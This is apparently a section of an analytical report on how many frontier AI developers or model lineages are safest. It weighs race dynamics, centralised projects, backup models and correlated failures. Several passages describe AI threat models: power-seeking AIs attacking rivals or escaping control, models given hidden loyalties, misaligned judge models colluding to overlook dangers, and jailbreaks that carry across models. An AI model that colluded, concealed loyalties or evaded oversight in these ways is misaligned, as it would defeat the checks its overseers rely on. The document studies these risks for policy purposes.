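A company can also use several lineages on purpose, to protect itself if one fails. The cheapest way is to keep a second model on standby. Its engineers connect their software to both models, write instructions that work for each, and test the second one regularly. If each developer releases four models a year, the engineers have eight releases to test instead of four. They also need to learn the second model's weaknesses, which may be quite different from the first's.

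Replacing a model can take a long time without such preparation. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model that it had built into a larger system. That was the hardest case it described, so the figure isn't typical of all 25 model families.

Suppose the payments company in the earlier example would lose $1 million for every month without a working model. Replacing model A would take six months from scratch, or one week with model B on standby, so having B ready would avoid about $5.75 million in losses. If there is a 5% chance each year that A becomes unusable, standby saves an average of about $290,000 a year. Keeping B ready is worth the money if it costs $200,000 a year in engineers' time and testing.

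This can easily change if B is weaker or has some of the same flaws. If B does the work less well and the company still loses $200,000 a month while using it, the average saving falls to $230,000. If B also shares the fault a third of the time, the saving falls to about $150,000, and standby costs more than it is worth. The strongest alternatives may be the most likely to share the fault, so paying for a better second model may not solve both problems.

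Using the second model every day as a checker costs more. Computing may be a small part of the added cost. If B costs a tenth as much as A and reads everything A writes, the computing bill rises by about 10%. But people also have to investigate B's objections. If B reviews 200 software changes a week and wrongly objects to 10% of them, and each objection takes half an hour to resolve, engineers spend 10 hours a week on false alarms. That time is easier to justify for software that moves money than for the company's website.

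A third option is to divide the work between A and B. If either suddenly fails, only part of the business stops, and staff already know how to use the other. But the weaker model does its share of the work less well, even if the stronger one never fails.

An open-weight model makes a convenient backup because its developer cannot switch off a copy that a company has already downloaded. The company still needs processors to run it, which may be expensive in an emergency if many others want them at the same time. It also has no guarantee that a successor will be available. The House chairmen note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* describes American plans to act against some Chinese AI companies, and possible Chinese limits on exports of open-weight models.

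The chairmen compare these models with Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which became so common in American networks that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. A company can replace software without removing hardware, so the cost per customer should usually be lower. But the chairmen are right that a model can be harder to find. Another firm can download it, rename it and build it into a product without saying where it came from. A company that buys two such products may believe it has two independent suppliers when both depend on the same Qwen model.

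### Leaving a faulty supplier

Competition also hurts unreliable developers because their customers can leave. A company that can switch models has more influence over its supplier, and keeping a second model ready makes its threat to leave more believable.

But customers leave over a flaw only if they find out about it. Suppose a developer could prevent a serious flaw by spending $15 million on tests, and would lose $50 million in business if the flaw became public. If the chance of that is 20%, its expected loss is $10 million, so it saves money by skipping the tests. If the chance is 40%, its expected loss is $20 million, and the tests are worth their cost. If customers had no rival to switch to, the developer might lose almost nothing even if the flaw became public.

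Rivals can make a model's flaws more likely to be found, because they gain by finding them. Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to publish how easily it got past GLM-5.3's safeguards, but the information is still useful to buyers. Rivals are less likely to report tests on which their own models did badly, so buyers also need tests from someone who doesn't sell models. Government tests such as CAISI's help because every buyer can use the same results, and a developer that has done good safety work can then charge for it.

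In Tsoy's model, adding more developers lowers the fees they can charge but doesn't change how much safety work they do. Each customer has better alternatives and so will pay less, but it values an extra dollar of safety work as much as before. This result is reassuring for ordinary accidents, though it again assumes that customers can see the safety work. It also requires switching to be somewhat difficult, because otherwise the developers would compete their profits away and leave the market.

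A capable new model can be slow to attract users. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it was the strongest Chinese model that CAISI had tested. A month after release, it had only a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Potential users may have worried about its reliability or not heard of it.

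## What would be gained and lost with one developer or a few?

Having fewer developers would reduce several of the costs described so far but also remove some of the protection. The size of both effects depends on what replaces the existing companies. A government could merge them into one project, or they could merge with one another until two or three were left. One organisation could also own several lineages and keep them separate.

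In October 2026, Sam Altman described three possible outcomes of the AI race to OpenAI's staff, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. One, which he seemed to prefer, was an international regulator like the agency that inspects nuclear sites. Another was a merger of the main developers into a single body that would supply models to cooperating countries. In the third, which he called obviously bad, one company would use the wealth from self-improving AI to deprive everyone else of processors.

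### One Western project

In an essay for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson consider merging all Western (by which they mostly mean American) AGI projects or closing all but the leader. They expect a single project to reduce racing at home, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside it might still compete and regulation could slow separate companies too. A single project would also end any competition between developers to be safest.

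The effect of a single American project on the race with China is unclear. The project could pool American processors and extend its lead, giving it more time to pause later. But China might respond by merging its own developers, or try to slow the United States, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced processors are made. Bureaucracy could also slow the project enough to cancel the gain. And if the government had justified the project as a way to beat China, it might find a pause politically harder, even with a longer lead. In Gan's race model, even two racing labs are far more dangerous than labs bound by a common rule, so much of the danger would remain if one American project still faced one Chinese project.

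Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a single project would concentrate power:

- No other Western developer would have the expertise and the motive to expose misconduct. Somebody inside the project could more easily give its models a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden tendency to serve one person or group.
- The project would not have to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, so everybody else would have less access to advanced AI.
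- The project and the government would probably work more closely together, and each would be less able to check the other.

In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control of the country. Hadshar and Davidson therefore judge that centralising is "probably net bad", but call this very uncertain. They could be wrong if several projects turned out to be impossible to secure, if governments never regulated separate companies well, or if China did not speed up much in response to centralisation.

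Their verdict also depends on how likely they think AI is to escape human control. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Suppose a single project would cut that risk by a fifth but add 5 percentage points to the risk of a dictatorship, and the two outcomes are equally bad. The project would then do more good than harm only if the risk from misaligned AI were above 25%. It would cut a 10% risk by 2 points and a 50% risk by 10. People who agree about everything else can therefore disagree about centralising if they estimate this risk differently.

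### The case for a monopoly

The best-developed argument for centralising is in the philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026). MacAskill expects that AI may at some point improve itself very quickly, and thinks that being able to pause then, even for a few months at a time, could be hugely valuable. Unlike a company with close rivals, a project with a monopoly can do this safely. It could also hold back dangerous uses of AI while it develops helpful ones, and would find it easier to secure its weights.

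*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the alternative in harsher terms, warning that officials who fear falling behind might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. If several powers did so, the result would be "global Russian roulette". Each country might consider its own gamble reasonable, but everyone would be exposed to all of them.

Both arguments are strongest for a monopoly that covers the whole world. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposes one in which a single facility would develop all advanced AI and a moratorium would apply everywhere else. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a global project would let developers slow down without being overtaken. But the project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation between states, and could become more powerful than any one of its members.

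MacAskill's own proposal is less ambitious. It is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, and countries that refused to stop such training would lose all AI-related trade. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of at least six founding members.

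One part of the plan conflicts with the aim of slowing down. To get well ahead of outsiders, the project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for more control over the final stages. That is a good trade only if the project pauses when it matters. If China stayed outside the project and close behind it, the project would reach the dangerous stage earlier without gaining the freedom to stop.

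MacAskill favours an international project only tentatively and shares Hadshar and Davidson's worry about concentrated power. They disagree mainly about whether good design can contain that risk.

### Making a central project safer

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out what a centralized US project would need, but takes no position on whether the United States should have one. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal authority to block the training of a new model. The project would stop at set checkpoints until its staff had made a positive case that continuing was safe. Both leaders and technical staff could call an emergency pause. A team separate from the one managing the risks would estimate their size.

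Bad news would also have to travel quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could remain anonymous by having a representative argue their case.

These measures would replace some of what rivals do now, but only as long as the project obeys them. If a government project overruled its board, its researchers would have no other frontier developer in the country to join. Hadshar and Davidson wrote that they had not seen a plan that came close to explaining what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks once it had huge amounts of power.

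MacAskill's answer is partly physical. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If the technology allowed it, each founding member would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could use the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These controls would be harder to evade than a written rule. But the switches would have to keep working even if the project, which could afford the best engineers in the world, tried to disable them, and the founders would have to be willing to use them against their most powerful ally.

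Hadshar and Davidson suggest instead that the project do only pretraining and safety testing, then share its models with many companies, which would fine-tune them and compete for customers. That would spread access and commercial power, but it would not preserve separate lineages, because every company's product would share the same pretraining.

### One powerful AI or several

The argument so far concerns who controls AI, but *The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, considers what would happen if nobody did. They imagine AIs that seek power and can improve themselves, and suppose that each new one has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one AI defeats all others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If many AIs survive, about a tenth of them will be friendly, and people may be able to ally with those or even with some of the rest. Kirk-Giannini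 and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several comparable AIs are safer than one.

This depends on what a friendly minority can do. The table takes ten AIs whose values are independent of one another:

| Chance that each AI is friendly | One AI: it is friendly | Ten AIs: at least one is friendly | Ten AIs: all are friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
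| 90% | 90% | Almost 100% | 35% |

Ten AIs are always safer than one if a single friendly AI can protect people, but always more dangerous if a single hostile AI can destroy them. In the second case, the added danger is greatest when alignment usually works. Both results assume that whether one AI turns out hostile is independent of whether the others do. If every developer used the same flawed training method, all ten might turn out hostile together, and ten would be no safer than one.

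Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then work out when several AIs would survive. Let *A* be the time the first AI needs to prepare an attack that would disable the second, *D* the time the second needs to prepare a defence, and *L* the second AI's lag behind the first. The first AI wins outright if

*A* < *L* + *D*.

For example, suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. If the second AI is 15 days behind, its defence is ready on day 18 and it survives. If it is 60 days behind, its defence is ready on day 63, more than a month too late. By this reasoning, a lineage seven months behind the leader couldn't counter it unless attacks took more than seven months to prepare. Lineages much further behind than that can still be useful for checking payment software.

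More projects tend to shorten the lag between the leader and its closest rival. An attacker would also have to defeat more opponents, and if it did not know whether it was ahead, it would have more reason to defend itself first.

The model assumes that the AIs act only once and cannot strike bargains. Several AIs might also fight a long war that killed or injured human bystanders. More fundamentally, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that having more projects makes it harder for humanity to agree never to build such AIs, and harder to detect and disable one before it escapes. They therefore doubt that adding projects makes people safer overall. *The Polarity Problem* better supports keeping the leading projects close together, if dangerous AIs are coming anyway, than starting another lineage.

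### Two or three merged developers

A partial merger would keep at least one independent check. If OpenAI and Anthropic each absorbed several competitors, either could still expose the other's mistakes, and a researcher who resigned from one could join the other. The merger might also keep most of the benefit of a second opinion, since the second lineage brought nearly all of the improvement in the earlier example of reviewers with a common blind spot.

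Two developers would be a weaker safeguard against an outage than six. If six equal developers served the market and one had to withdraw its models, each of the others would need a fifth more computing power to take over its customers. If there were only two, the remaining developer would need twice as much.

OpenAI promised something close to a merger in its 2018 charter, saying it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values, and help it instead, if that project came close to building AGI first. In November 2023, just after dismissing Altman, OpenAI's board asked Dario Amodei to replace him and discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, according to a Reuters report retold in 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局* (2026). Amodei declined both. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over how to build AI safely, so a merger would have meant settling that disagreement in one side's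 favour.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to get some of the benefits of a merger while staying separate. They plan to launch a joint safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that the companies' worries about antitrust law have made many people suspect other motives. A merger would make this suspicion much stronger, because it would permanently remove a competitor.

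### Several lineages under one owner

One organisation could instead train two or three lineages with separate teams, data and graders, as Airbus did with its flight-control programs. The lineages would not compete for customers, so the organisation could delay them all to finish a safety test. They could also share guards, secure buildings and some safety staff. With the earlier illustrative figures, three lineages that shared their test designers would need 80 safety researchers instead of 120, but any gap in the tests would affect all three.

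With only one developer or a few, we might lose surprisingly little protection against ordinary mistakes. On Chen's exam questions, failures were only slightly more correlated between models from the same developer than between models from rival developers. For a given failure rate, those correlations imply that a second model from the same developer would provide 87% to 97% as much protection as one from a rival. Those models were not trained to be different, so a developer that trained its models to differ might get more protection.

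But exam questions don't measure mistakes made by the owner. If the owner's managers misjudge a danger or cut the safety budget, every lineage is affected. The owner could also give all of them the same secret loyalty, and a court order or bankruptcy could stop them all at once. Separate lineages under one owner therefore protect reasonably well against accidents in training, but poorly against the abuse of power that worries Hadshar and Davidson.

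No frontier developer appears to maintain two full lineages for this purpose. Google came closest, though not as a safety measure. Until April 2023 it had two research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, which trained separate large language models such as PaLM and Chinchilla. Google then merged the groups to speed up its work, and the combined group concentrated on one family, Gemini. The same reason would apply to almost any company, because a second lineage takes processors and researchers that could improve the first, and customers pay for the best model.

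A government could pay to keep lineages separate where a company would not choose to. MacAskill's plan would let the project hire more than one company to develop its models. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends separate teams for different lines of safety research, but would let them merge if one approach looked especially promising. Merging would defeat the purpose of a backup lineage, so its budget would need protection from managers who wanted to put the money into the most promising approach.

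### Can anyone choose the number?

Economics might determine the number of developers before anyone chooses it. An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued that AI fits this description. Training a model costs a great deal but answering one more question costs little, so the developer with the most customers has the lowest average cost. Its users also supply data that improve the model, which attracts more users.

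Goldstein (who also co-wrote *The Polarity Problem*) and Salib disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026). They argue that the cost of training is modest compared with the market. GPT-5 may have cost $1 billion to train, while OpenAI expected over $13 billion of revenue in 2025. The cost of matching a given model also halves about every eight months, so a $1 billion model would cost about $125 million to match two years later. User data matter less now that developers improve models mainly through reinforcement learning on problems they design themselves. Customers who like different things about Claude and ChatGPT may also keep paying for both.

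This argument is convincing about prices but less so about the number of independent frontier lineages, because a final training run is a small part of what a lineage costs. OpenAI's research expenses in 2025 were $19 billion, more than the revenue Goldstein and Salib cite. They reply that frontier companies lose money because they are investing heavily in research and growth, but a developer has to keep investing that heavily to stay at the frontier. The cheap followers in their argument are about six months behind, and some have probably been trained on the leaders' outputs. A market can therefore be very competitive and still have only two or three lineages that could replace the leader.

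How many developers can survive depends on how much customers pay beyond the cost of serving them. If that surplus is $200 billion a year and each frontier lineage needs $50 billion for research and training, the market can support four equal developers. If the surplus then doubles while the cost of a lineage quadruples, the market can support only two. Hadshar and Davidson similarly argue that rising costs lead to fewer projects but not necessarily to one.

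A developer whose AI could speed up its own research might pull away from its rivals. To prevent this, Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. That would keep rivals close, but they would be building on the leader's model, so the rule could reduce the number of independent lineages even if it preserved the number of companies.

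Governments can influence the number of frontier developers through merger law, subsidies and access to processors. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the US president might be able to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to reserve so many processors for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether the law allows this is disputed.

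No government can set the number of frontier developers worldwide. If the United States merged its developers, countries left outside would have more reason to start their own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) already proposes a joint project for countries other than the two leading AI powers, citing Airbus and the European physics laboratory CERN as precedents. MacAskill lists an "Airbus for AGI" among the threats American allies could use to bargain for a share of control. An American merger could therefore remove several well-funded lineages at home and add one abroad that has less experience of safety work and a strong incentive to catch up.

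## How large must the benefit be to cover the costs?

An extra lineage can make a catastrophe more likely by speeding up the race, and less likely if its models stop other models from causing one. Both effects change the same number, the catastrophe probability, so we can compare them directly. Let *P*₁ be the probability without the extra lineage, and *P*₂ the probability after it has joined the race but before anyone counts the protection it gives. The lineage breaks even if it prevents a share

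1 − *P*₁/*P*₂

of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur.

### The break-even share

Gan's race model supplies both probabilities. Out of 100 imagined worlds, 53 end in catastrophe with two racing labs and 75 with three. The third lab therefore has to prevent 22 of those 75 catastrophes, or 29%, to keep people as safe as they were with two. A fourth lab raises the number to 81, so it has to prevent 6 of them, or about 7%, to keep the risk where it was with three. A fifth adds no catastrophes and doesn't have to prevent any, because four labs already race as fast as they can.

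The second lab adds by far the most risk. A lab with no rivals has the same reason to go slowly as labs under a common rule, which gives a 6% probability of catastrophe. The second lab raises that to 53%, so it would have to prevent 89% of catastrophes to offset the added risk. In the earlier example of reviewers with a common blind spot, the second lineage also provided nearly all of the protection, so the second lab may bring most of the benefit as well as most of the risk. This calculation leaves out the danger that a single developer would gain too much power.

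In Gan's model, labs never catch one another's mistakes, so diversity has no benefit and the figures measure only its cost. This lets us ask separately whether the benefit is large enough to cover that cost. But the model's probabilities depend on scenario assumptions, and the break-even share changes with those assumptions.

| Assumption | Two labs | Three labs | Share the third must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
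| Gan's baseline | 53% | 75% | 29% |
| A head start is half as decisive | 33% | 49% | 33% |
| A head start makes no difference | 9% | 12% | 25% |
| A head start is twice as decisive | 81% | 81% | 0% |
| Each lab adds its own danger | 55% | 75% | 27% |
| Three labs carry a 25% risk | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| Polborn's example | 6.7% | 6.1% | None |

Gan published the three-lab figures. The two-lab figures in Gan's model, except the baseline, are approximations from applying the hurdle formula and interpolating between published results.

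In a milder race, the third lab must prevent a slightly larger share of catastrophes to offset the risk it adds. If a head start is half as decisive, the lab adds 16 percentage points of risk instead of 22, but total risk also falls, from 75% to 49%, so the share it must prevent rises from about 29% to 33%. The share is low only if the newcomer hardly changes how the others behave. That could be because they are already racing as fast as they can, or because a third rival makes everybody slightly more careful, as in Polborn's model. If a newcomer raised the probability of catastrophe by only a tenth, from 50% to 55%, it would need to prevent 9% of catastrophes.

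### What a third checker can prevent

Suppose that two models are already monitoring for dangers, and that a catastrophe happens only if every model misses the danger. If a third model is added, each model misses 10% of dangers, and the third model's failures are independent of the others', it would prevent 90% of the remaining catastrophes, three times the share needed to cover its cost.

With correlated failures, the answer depends on why the models fail together. If dangers vary smoothly in how hard they are to spot, the third model prevents a share

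(1 − *p*)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

of the catastrophes that the first two would have let through, where *p* is the chance that a model misses a danger and ρ is the failure correlation. It prevents much less if certain dangers defeat every model, because those are most of what the first two miss.

| Failure correlation | Third model, smooth | Third model, some dangers defeat all | Fourth model, smooth | Fourth model, some dangers defeat all |
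|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 38% | 68% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 48% | 12% | 39% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 4% | 23% | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 16% | 1% | 11% | Under 0.1% |
| Needed in Gan's baseline | 29% | 29% | 7% | 7% |

At a correlation of 0.5, about what researchers have found for rival models' ordinary mistakes, the third lineage only just breaks even in the smooth case. If some dangers defeat every model, it breaks even only when the correlation is below about 0.14. A fourth lineage needs a much smaller benefit to cover its costs, and in the smooth case it breaks even at any correlation up to about 0.79. But if the first three share a blind spot, a fourth is nearly useless unless it is built differently.

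These figures are generous because they assume that people submit every dangerous action to the third model and stop whenever it objects. If people did this for only half of the would-be catastrophes, the third model would have to catch 59% of those to prevent 29% overall. In the smooth case, that requires a correlation below about 0.2. If people did this for less than a third, no correlation would be low enough for the lineage to break even.

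### When one bad model is enough

A single bad model is enough to cause some catastrophes, so an extra lineage makes them more likely even if developers don't race. In the earlier example of independent models that each fail 10% of the time, adding a third model raises the risk from 19% to 27%. The third model would have to prevent 30% of these catastrophes to cancel the increase, and it can't prevent any without a way to intervene.

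A lineage with new flaws is therefore the best one to add when somebody is checking, and the worst when nobody is.

In the discussion of Hadshar and Davidson's essay on merging Western projects, one reader compared each project to another draw from an urn that contains some disastrous AIs. The reader argued that people should draw as rarely as they can, because destroying is easier than defending. Another participant replied that one good project might save the rest, for instance by finding and sharing a reliable way to align AI, or by showing convincingly that the usual training methods produce dangerous models. Such evidence would make every developer's work safer, so a lineage could be worth keeping even if it didn't check anyone's output. This participant expected the benefit to outweigh the danger for the next few years, but thought the balance could reverse once AI could design weapons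 capable of ending the world.

The reply seems right for present models, since people can still repair most of their failures. It is less reassuring for Gan's scenario, which begins only when AI can automate the engineering of new AI.

### What the money could have bought

On this scale, money matters only because it could have gone toward reducing the risk in another way. A government might, for example, have to choose between paying for a fourth lab and paying for more safety research at the existing three. In Gan's model, doubling the share of computing that each of three labs spends on safety, from 5% to 10%, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 67.5%, even though the labs respond by racing somewhat faster. The extra safety research uses computing equal to 15% of one lab's total, compared with 100% for a fourth lab.

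To match the benefit of the safety research, the fourth lab would have to lower the probability of catastrophe from 81% to 67.5%. That means preventing 17% of catastrophes instead of 7%, while still using more than six times as much computing as the research. If the three labs raised their safety share to 25%, which takes 60% of one lab's computing, the fourth lab would have to prevent about 34% of catastrophes to match the benefit.

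This comparison matters less for a lab funded by private investors and customers, because they would probably not have funded safety research at its rivals instead.

### Which unknowns decide the answer

The failure correlation for dangerous behaviour could by itself turn a clear gain into a clear loss, and nobody has measured it. Some evidence suggests it is high for misuse. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that prompts which get past one model's safeguards often work on others, and warns of rare disasters that strike many systems together. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare seven alignment techniques against seven ways they can fail, and stress that adding layers of protection helps only to the extent that the layers fail under different conditions. Rival developers use many of the same techniques, so a condition that defeats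 a technique in one lineage could defeat it in several.

How much a newcomer changes its rivals' caution is almost as uncertain. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. The danger depends only on the most advanced firm, so a lineage that stays behind adds none directly. If every firm sees immediately when another stops, no firm will pass a certain limit, even in a race that would otherwise continue. At that limit, the last firm still running would want to stop, so the firm that stops before it can do so safely, and so on back to the first. The argument works for any number of firms, though the limit may be further out with more of them.

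But this limit depends on trust as well as transparency. If firms think it fairly likely that a rival will never stop, they all race until there is a disaster. Trust would probably be harder to establish with more firms, because any one of them could be the one that never stops.

Experiments have not settled the matter. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models played a simulated AI race in groups of three to five, and their responses to being ahead or behind did not change steadily with group size. The findings are exploratory, and a language model's behavior in a game is poor evidence of how a company with investors will behave.

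Whether people use lineages to check one another is the easiest of these inputs to change. Developers' plans do not necessarily include such checks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes using the previous, already aligned generation of a developer's AI to judge the next. Both generations belong to the same lineage, so they may well share a flaw. The paper also discusses the risk of collusion, in which a misaligned judge deliberately ignores bad behaviour.

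A rival's model might be a better judge in both respects. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) cites an experiment by Keppo and colleagues in which language-model agents colluded less when there were more of them and when they ran on different algorithms. Different lineages could still learn to collude, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that safety methods that rely on several systems may be insufficient if people cannot detect collusion. If agents collude to miss the same danger, their errors in effect have a correlation of 1, regardless of how they score on exam questions.

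### Published comparisons

Nobody appears to have published a calculation that weighs how much an extra AI lineage worsens racing against the protection it gives. Researchers have modeled AI races and studied correlated errors separately. Other relevant research is scarce. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of papers that connect AI safety with AI ethics, found only six papers on the collective safety of many systems, fewer than on any of its other themes.

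The closest attempt is Hadshar and Davidson's essay for Forethought. They consider racing, security and the concentration of power in turn, without assigning probabilities to the results. They tentatively oppose a merger, mainly because of the concentration of power, which the break-even calculation omits. They would rather improve whichever arrangement the world ends up with than push for either. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* favours having several powerful actors, but it also calls the two sets of risks hard to compare.

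Researchers have compared benefits and costs more exactly for related questions. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that power over the future is best shared among about 10,000 to a million people, assuming that they differ as much as randomly chosen humans do. More people bring more moral views, which helps them bargain and reflect but also makes conflict more likely. We can't infer much from this range about how many AI developers there should be, since one lineage could serve millions of people with different values.

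A study of farming comes closer to the mathematics of lineages. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) asks when some farmers should switch from the most accurate model to a less accurate one, so that they do not all make the same mistake. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the two models' average errors, with *r*₂ the larger, and let ρ now be the correlation between the errors that one model makes on different farms. With many farmers, the first switches help if

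λ > (*r*₂ − *r*₁) / 2(ρ*r*₁ − σ),

where λ is how much extra harm comes from errors that coincide, and σ is the covariance between the two models' errors.

For example, let *r*₁ be 1, *r*₂ be 1.2 and ρ be 0.5. If the models' errors are unrelated, switching helps once λ is above 0.2. If σ is 0.3, λ has to be above 0.5, and if σ is 0.5 or more, switching never helps. The formula doesn't include a race, but it leads to the same conclusion about similarity: a second model that makes nearly the same mistakes is not worth even a small loss of quality.

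*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) compares ways for companies to choose job applicants. Companies made the best choices overall when they all used one algorithm that combined several independent estimates. They did almost as well when each used a different algorithm, and worse when they shared an ordinary algorithm. In that case the benefit came from having several independent judgements, which did not need separate owners.
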